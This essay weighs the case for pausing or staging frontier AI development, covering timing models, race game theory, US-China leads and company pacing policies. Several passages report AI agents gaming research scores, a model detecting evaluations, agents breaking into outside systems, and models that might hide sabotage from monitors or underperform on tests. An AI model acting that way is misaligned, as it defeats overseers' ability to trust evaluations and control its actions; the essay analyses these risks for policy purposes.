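Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become, matters more than settling space quickly. He considers how many people could live if humanity settled the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. Even his lowest estimate implies that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting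 existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. A 1% chance of losing that future then means losing ten million years on average. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion.

Almost any useful delay would pass this test, as long as it ends. A permanent ban on advanced AI might keep humanity from ever settling the galaxies. If a pause cut the risk from AI by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of lasting forever and preventing that settlement, it would do more harm than good by this standard.

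The argument also gives people who don't exist yet the same weight as people alive today. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people have to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper works out that case in detail.

### If only people alive today count

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years,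 more than the 40 people have now. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

Now or later is a more realistic choice than now or never. About 0.75% of people die each year. If success would save everyone still alive, a year's delay pays when it cuts the risk of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This calculation assumes that:

- only people alive today count, and they all count equally
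- success would save everyone at once, for so long that one more or less year of ordinary life makes no difference
- failure would kill everyone
- nothing else would save the people who die during the delay, and no other catastrophe would happen in that year
- the delay ends on time.

If 10,000 people face a 10% risk of dying from the launch of AI, 9,000 survive on average if it happens now. If it happens in a year, 75 have already died and 9,925 are left. If the risk has fallen to 9% by then, 9,032 survive on average, so the delay was worth it. If it has fallen only to 9.5%, 8,982 survive, which is fewer than if the launch had happened immediately. The break-even point is a risk of about 9.3%, a reduction of 0.7 points. When the starting risk is higher, a smaller reduction is enough to justify the delay, because the people who die while waiting had a smaller chance of being saved anyway.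 If the risk starts at 50%, a reduction of 0.4 points is enough.

The last assumption matters a lot. If the delay had a 2% chance of becoming permanent, the risk in the example would have to fall by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.7. PauseAI would guard against a permanent delay by stating in advance when development can resume, but it would allow that only once provably safe AI can be built, which may never be possible.

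Bostrom's own timing model assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay, in years, is

(1/s) × ln[p(d + s) ÷ (d − d₁)]

Here p is the risk that launching today kills everyone, s is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk, d is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and d₁ is the much lower rate after it. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, launching at once is best. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

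| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. A short delay is enough if research moves very fast, and there is no point in waiting if it achieves nothing.

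These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate of 0.75%. At 2.5%, about 22% of people would die within ten years, compared with about 7% at 0.75%. Most people now alive are fairly young, so most of their deaths are still decades away. Using 0.75% raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about eleven years. This estimate is slightly too long because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. At a 5% risk, the formula still gives no delay, because the first year of research would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point.

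The best time to launch also depends on how people value the distant future. In the basic model, if there is no safety progress, launching at once is best even at a 50% risk. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, never launching is best at that risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Such caution also lengthens the best delays.

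People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying this year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would need a reduction of up to ten points. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch.

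The mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by this line of argument, and objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that he sets future generations aside and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. The models are most useful for showing what someone has to believe to favour speed: that only people alive today matter much, that success would give them very long lives, and that waiting would lower the risk only slowly.

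### What would people do with the time?

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat and attack computer systems, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in, so researchers can study such failures directly. Amodei believes even one or two more years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He therefore wants to slow frontier AI development without halting it.

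By the simple calculation above, a two-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 1.5% of people now alive. If the risk from AI is 10%, safety research would have to lower it to about 8.6% in that time to offset those deaths. That is far short of a great reduction, so the delay would be worthwhile if Amodei is even roughly right about what the extra time would achieve. But he doesn't put a number on the reduction, and he runs a company whose competitive position depends on how any slowdown works.

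PauseAI thinks the time before dangerous models arrive matters too, because protests, lobbying and negotiations can take many years to produce a treaty. A campaign that waits for those models will probably finish too late. PauseAI also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to treat an uncertain deadline as if it were the earliest possible one.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Extra time may be more useful now because AI can do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

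Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five tests. A method got credit only if it improved every score. The rules also excluded methods that copied answers from a stronger model or significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

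In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods AI agents found for fixing alignment failures closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect ones. The methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

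The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

AI companies will need weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe, and another trial came closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

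The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues could catch this partly because the agents described it in their reasoning. But *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which even a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the score.

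The study is also evidence that safety researchers learned useful things from the weak models of 2023. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique published that year. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though this was tried only once. Researchers did the 2023 work without a pause, so its usefulness doesn't prove that a pause that year would have been worthwhile.

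### Safety research that is hard to score

The agents did well because they had scores to improve. Much safety research has no such score, including work on whether a model more capable than its examiners is hiding something. Someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI is still poor at this.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had already compared the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily shift by five points through luck, so 60% is barely better than guessing. The other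 models did no better than chance.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals would work. Still, the scores give no reason to let the models choose the direction of safety research.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Some alignment failures may appear only after agents have worked on a task for days, and running more agents wouldn't make those experiments shorter. Extra time may therefore be most valuable for the safety research that AI speeds up least.

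### Early time and late time

A month of safety research may be much more useful once highly capable AI exists than before, because researchers can study the system they want to make safe instead of a weaker one, and can use it to help with the research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that safety may require a lot of labour quickly, and that human researchers are slow and few.

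Bostrom builds this into a later version of his model. In one scenario, safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until AI with general human-level ability exists. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for just under four months, drops to 25% for the following year, and returns to 5%. In the first four months the risk falls by about 30%, as much as in seven years of earlier work. A risk of 20% would fall to 14% after four months and 10.5% after 16 months, but another year would lower it by only half a percentage point. The resulting strategy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until such AI exists, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He also finds that ending the pause based on safety test results is better than fixing its length in advance.

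Bostrom assumed these rates, and nobody has measured them. The agent study makes a burst of progress plausible for failures that tests can score, but the *TASTE* results suggest a smaller burst for everything else.

The strategy also requires people to stop at the right moment, which they may not recognise. Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can detect when someone is evaluating it, which makes it hard to know whether it is safe or just behaves well during tests. The reasoning behind the strategy also makes it easy to keep putting off the pause, because next year's models will always be better to study and better at helping. In a fast takeoff, the last good moment to pause could pass within weeks.

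Suppose people can slow AI development only once, and a month of safety work will be worth three times as much after AI research is automated as it is now. Waiting is better only if they have more than a one-in-three chance of managing to slow down later. With Bostrom's rates, which make the first months of a later slowdown over twenty times as valuable, a one-in-twenty chance would be enough. The case for waiting therefore depends mostly on how much more valuable safety work will become, which nobody has yet observed.

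People could slow down more than once, but Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, they may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. PauseAI thinks pausing too late is the more likely mistake. Even a government that agrees with Bostrom has to start preparing early, because the four months when a pause would do the most good are too short to prepare one.

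## Does competition make caution impossible?

Many people agree that extra time would be useful but doubt that any developer can take it without falling behind. A company that spends six more months testing a model may find that a less careful competitor has released a better one. The careful company then loses customers, investors and researchers, and with them its influence over how people build the most capable AI. If this happens to every careful developer, caution changes who builds superintelligence but doesn't make it safer. Caution could even make superintelligence more dangerous, because the least careful developers would be ahead when safety matters most.

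In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applies the race argument to countries.

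### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the race argument into a mathematical model. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 70% chance the AI works as intended and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

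Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. When µ is close to 0, cutting corners is almost the only way to win, so every team gives up safety. Another number, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another and is the same for every team. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

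Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.1. What happens depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Cutting safety to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but a tenth of those wins would be disasters, so its chance of success would fall slightly.
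- If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team wins with a safety of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can afford a safety of only 0.4, the size of its lead, and the risk is 60%. If it chose 0.6, the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give the weaker team almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing.

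The table shows the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The real race has more than two teams. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of contenders in China.

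Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the teams take more risks. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety to give up, but without any knowledge of capabilities it can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome. The partial exception is that when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each team to know only its own.

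AI companies publish their test scores, so they are closer to the model's case where everyone knows everything. But this is a poor argument for secrecy, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The model also treats every precaution as lost speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had recently delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Precautions that prevent such setbacks may not slow development at all.

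### When winning can destroy the winner

Katja Grace argues in TIME that an arms race is the wrong model for AI development. A country that gets ahead in an ordinary arms race can win, but with AI, she writes, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be the losing move. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint too, and less carefully.

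Grace models this with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI, and a side that builds loses 1 point. A side that builds alone takes 10 points from the other. But if either side builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 points instead. Grace works out the case where that chance is 50%, and the table adds one lower and one higher chance. Each number in the table is your average result.

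| You | Rival | 10% risk of disaster | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Holds back | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| Hold back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Builds | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |

At a 10% risk, building is better for you whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both build and end up worse off than if you had both held back, which is the prisoner's dilemma Martin describes. At a 95% risk, nobody who understands the danger would build, even if the other side did.

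At a 50% risk, the best choice is to do whatever your rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both sides hold back, neither gains by starting to race, so each only needs enough confidence that the other will hold back too. With Grace's numbers, this holds for any risk between 45% and 90%.

Few people think the risk is that high, but in the game, human extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If a disaster meant losing 100 points instead of 10, the assurance game would begin at a risk of about 8%. At a 50% risk, holding back is the better choice in the original game only if you are more than 80% sure that your rival will hold back too. With the larger loss, being 8% sure is enough. At a 10% risk with the larger loss, you would need to be 80% sure, so trust matters most when the danger is moderate.

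Caution also requires both sides to believe in the danger. Suppose you put the risk at 50% and your rival puts it at 10%, with the original payoffs. Your rival will build whatever you do, and since you expect this, you will build too. Good evidence about the danger can therefore reduce the pressure to race, even though evidence about who is ahead can increase it.

Grace is right that competition alone doesn't prove that racing is the best choice. But a company's payoffs can differ from everyone else's. As she notes, whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people, while it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A company could then be in a prisoner's dilemma even when its country is in an assurance game.

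Grace also questions whether caution is useless when the other side races. In a more detailed model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety. The other side still does best by putting all its effort into safety. It gives up any chance of winning, but it brings the rival halfway to full safety. The loser of a race can therefore make the winner's AI safer, but how much safer depends on whether the winner uses the research, and nobody has good evidence that half of its value would carry over.

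### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to be careful. A company seven months ahead of an equally fast competitor could stop for seven months before the competitor caught up. It could instead work at half speed for 14 months, or at three-quarters speed for 28. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead while it slows down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

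The leader may have room for more caution than this if its research is also faster. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, but he thinks the extra compute could make the US company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then work at slightly more than half speed without losing any of its lead. The figure of 1.9 is rough, and the advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips in one project. But if three US companies shared the American total equally, each would still have three times as much compute as all of China.

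Parrack warns that China could eliminate much of the American lead almost overnight by stealing model weights or algorithms, or by training its own models on the output of better American ones (distillation). US companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government, so he would use some of the time gained from pacing to improve their security.

Copying also makes followers depend on the leader. *America First* argues that slowing the leading US models would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If so, US companies would lose less of their lead by slowing down than the simple calculation suggests.

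### How large are the leads?

The top US companies are much less far ahead of one another than they are of China. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best public model in spring 2026 scored 159, against 157 for Google, 156 for Anthropic and 155 for Meta, with overlapping error ranges. Between January and May, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months. At two points a month, OpenAI was about one to two months ahead of the other three companies. These scores leave out stronger models that companies used only internally, so the real order may have been different.

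A US company acting alone can therefore delay by weeks without falling behind, while US companies acting together can delay by months. This gives them a strong reason to coordinate, though some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

Estimates of how far China trails the US vary more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with an average of seven. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), found a performance gap of only 2.7%. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had "all but erased" the American lead.

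These findings conflict less than they seem to. A small percentage gap can represent many months of work. For example, the 8 points separating open and closed models on Epoch AI's index are only about 5% of the top score. The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Kimi K3 beat the leading US models at building the visible parts of websites, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind at cyberattacks. That comparison is uncertain because CAISI, the American tester, based Kimi K3's score on a single test with 41 tasks.

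The size of the gap also depends on how it is calculated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, so a new model rarely matches an older one's score exactly. Comparing a new Chinese model with the next better US model gives a different gap from comparing it with the next worse one.

US controls on the sale of advanced chips to China aim to preserve the US lead. CNAS (2025) predicted that the controls would widen the gap as they increasingly hindered Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

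CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the number of chips one Chinese developer can gather matters more than China's total. It finds that China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000, but that a single frontier model could require millions by 2030. Export controls should therefore matter more as training runs grow. If US developers slowed down by limiting the size of their training runs, China could more easily keep up with the chips it has.

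Ordinary safety rules would hardly affect America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would cost American developers perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. A slowdown of many months could reduce the lead more, but most people who propose a full pause want China to pause too.

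### Technologies that people have held back

Grace gives many examples of societies holding back valuable technologies, which some people argue never happens. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concerns about safety or ethics have also slowed nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without a formal agreement. China imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies.

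Economic pressure can also be weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

The best-known case of scientists restraining their own research involves recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some of these experiments. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a ban on the most dangerous ones. The halt lasted less than a year, and the field later produced valuable medicines. So researchers can pause their work and then resume it under rules, which is roughly what supporters of staged development want for AI.

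The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In 1975 most of the researchers worked at universities, and few companies had money at stake, whereas AI companies have investors who expect enormous profits. The biologists could also list risky experiments in advance, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A country that allowed human cloning might wait decades for any advantage, while a country that builds better AI could use it within months.

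Weapons are the closest comparison for countries that expect AI to bring a quick military advantage. Grace counts nuclear and biological weapons among the technologies that people have held back, but wonders whether that is just because they aren't very useful. Agreements have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but nine countries built them anyway. Countries have therefore sometimes held back despite competition, but there is little historical evidence that rival powers would give up a technology that each expected to be decisive.

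Restraint can also be a mistake. Trials of strep A vaccines were banned, and although a vaccine might have failed, one that worked would have saved a great many lives.

### Would a Chinese lead be a grave danger?

For the United States, the race argument depends on how bad losing would be. Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects projects associated with the Communist Party to take alignment risks that US companies are preventing. He thinks that even if those projects avoided a disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

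Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had better robots or used AI in more factories. A small lead on a test isn't enough to win a war, and drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well as good AI. Bauschard argues that a lead matters if it gives a country a specific advantage, such as a cyberattack that the other side can't detect or recover from, and if that advantage lasts beyond the next model release.

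He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. A large American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, according to which Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if it thought US companies were close to human-level AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a country that extends its lead may also increase enmity, which would reduce the safety gained from the larger lead.

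The evidence on whether Chinese developers are less careful is also mixed. The Chinese model Kimi K3 helped government testers with cyberattacks without refusing. But OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, so US companies aren't reliably preventing alignment failures either.

Amodei's best reply is that AI could become far more powerful than any current tool. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he compared it to a new country of 10 million people, all as capable as Nobel Prize winners in every field. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a large lead in compute and their main task is to avoid wasting it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

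A small lead could become decisive if AI research speeds itself up. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If earlier doublings took a steady 4.5 months, the leader's software starts out about 2.5 times as good as that of a rival six months behind. After about 17 months, the leader has completed nine doublings and the rival, still six months behind on the same path, only about three and a third, so the leader's software is about 50 times as good. If progress doesn't accelerate, the gap stays at about 2.5 times, and Bauschard's doubts are much stronger.

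But an explosion that fast would also leave both countries very little time to check whether they could control their AI. So the conditions that make a Chinese lead most dangerous also make it most dangerous for the United States to win by rushing. In Grace's game, a higher risk of disaster for both sides turns the race into a problem of mutual assurance, where each side prefers to be cautious if it can trust the other to do the same.

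## What would staged development consist of?

In staged development, developers settle in advance what they must show before each new step. Rivals who would both prefer to be careful have to agree on what being careful means and be able to check each other, and staged development is one way to do this.

Each stage needs a measured capability, a safety condition for models that have it, someone to check that condition, and a consequence if the developer fails to meet it. For example, if a model can do a week of AI research without help, the company is not allowed to use it for AI research until outside testers confirm that the company's monitoring would catch sabotage. Without outside testers, a company in a hurry could decide for itself that its monitoring is good enough, and if failing the test had no consequence, it could fail and carry on.

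A stage lasts until the developer meets the condition, which could take a week or never happen, whereas a six-month pause ends on schedule whatever people have learned by then.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a company plans to build a model that it expects to be much better at AI research than its current one. The table gives invented rules and results for this example.

| Next step | Condition | Result |
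|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Outside testers try to steal the current model's weights and fail | They succeed, so training starts three weeks late |
| Use it inside the company | In tests, it attacks no system that it wasn't told to attack | It passes |
| Let it do AI research | Monitoring catches at least 99% of its attempts at sabotage | Monitoring catches 94%, so the model waits eight weeks |
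| Release it to the public | Filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons | It passes |

To check the monitoring, the testers tell the model to hide sabotage in its code and count how often the company's monitoring program detects it. The program catches 282 of 300 attempts, or 94%. The company improves the program, and the testers repeat the test with new attempts. If the program still missed 1% of attempts, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. So if it catches all 300, the testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Catching 100 in a row would only show, with the same confidence, that it misses fewer than about 3%.

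This works only if the model performs as well as it can during the test. A model that recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra does, might keep its best methods of sabotage for later, and the company would then meet the condition without being safe.

The eight-week wait would also give the company a reason to weaken the rule. If a competitor is two months behind, the company loses almost its whole lead by waiting, and its managers will start to ask whether 94% is good enough. If they can change the condition themselves, they may well do so.

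### If-then commitments in company policies

AI companies have written rules of this kind since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In these "if-then commitments", a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter security and filters.

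These policies have loopholes for competition. Anthropic originally promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

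California law gives the policies some legal force. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes at its September 2026 revenue. The companies also write the policies themselves and can change them if they publish their reasons.

One of the most important conditions has now been met. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Weeks later, Amodei announced new precautions and asked Congress to impose stricter ones on the whole industry.

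### Amodei's plan for pacing

In January 2026 Amodei still thought it would be impossible to slow AI development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). In June Anthropic called for a way for developers and governments to slow down or pause together (Quartz, 2026). By September Amodei wanted to slow down, he said, because AI had begun to speed up AI development drastically and AI agents had attacked outside systems during a test.

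*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law now makes this difficult. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

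The evaluators matter most for the other two steps. A promise to slow down does little to reassure a competitor who can't verify it. Evaluators inside Anthropic could tell OpenAI whether Anthropic is keeping a promise without revealing how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has started it.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require:

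- a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally
- tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a block on training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean that models build their successors, which build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but companies have for years used it for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to draw a line between these two extremes with a waiting period. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.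 He compares the waiting period to the control rods that prevent a runaway reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The last item on the list is staged development in the full sense, because the next step depends on safety. The waiting period is a cruder version, because it ends on a fixed day unless the agency extends it.

Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to research how to make future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it immediately. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest part of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the programs that detect misuse, and it is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security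 work.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has not agreed to wait 60 days unilaterally, and nobody outside the company can make it keep to 14 days.

### How could a government define a speed limit?

A limit on training compute is the easiest to explain, but better software weakens it. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example, a company can use the same amount of compute a year later to train a model that would need more than six times as much today. A fixed limit may also miss important models. SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ calculations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than that to train.

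A limit on research compute would target the experiments that drive better software. It would work well only if AI researchers can't replace those experiments with more thinking. A company could evade the limit by recording research as product development or by running experiments on another firm's chips.

A government could instead limit how fast capabilities grow. The best models gain about two points a month on Epoch AI's index, so a limit of 12 points a year would halve the pace. But companies can't know a model's exact score before they train it. If a new model scored 20 points higher, the company could not use it until the limit allowed. To avoid this delay, the company might train the model to do badly on the tests or show the testers a weaker version.

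Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to track a model's pretraining loss, which is the error in its text predictions after pretraining. A lower loss means better predictions, and the measure doesn't depend on test questions. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a good candidate for tracking progress.

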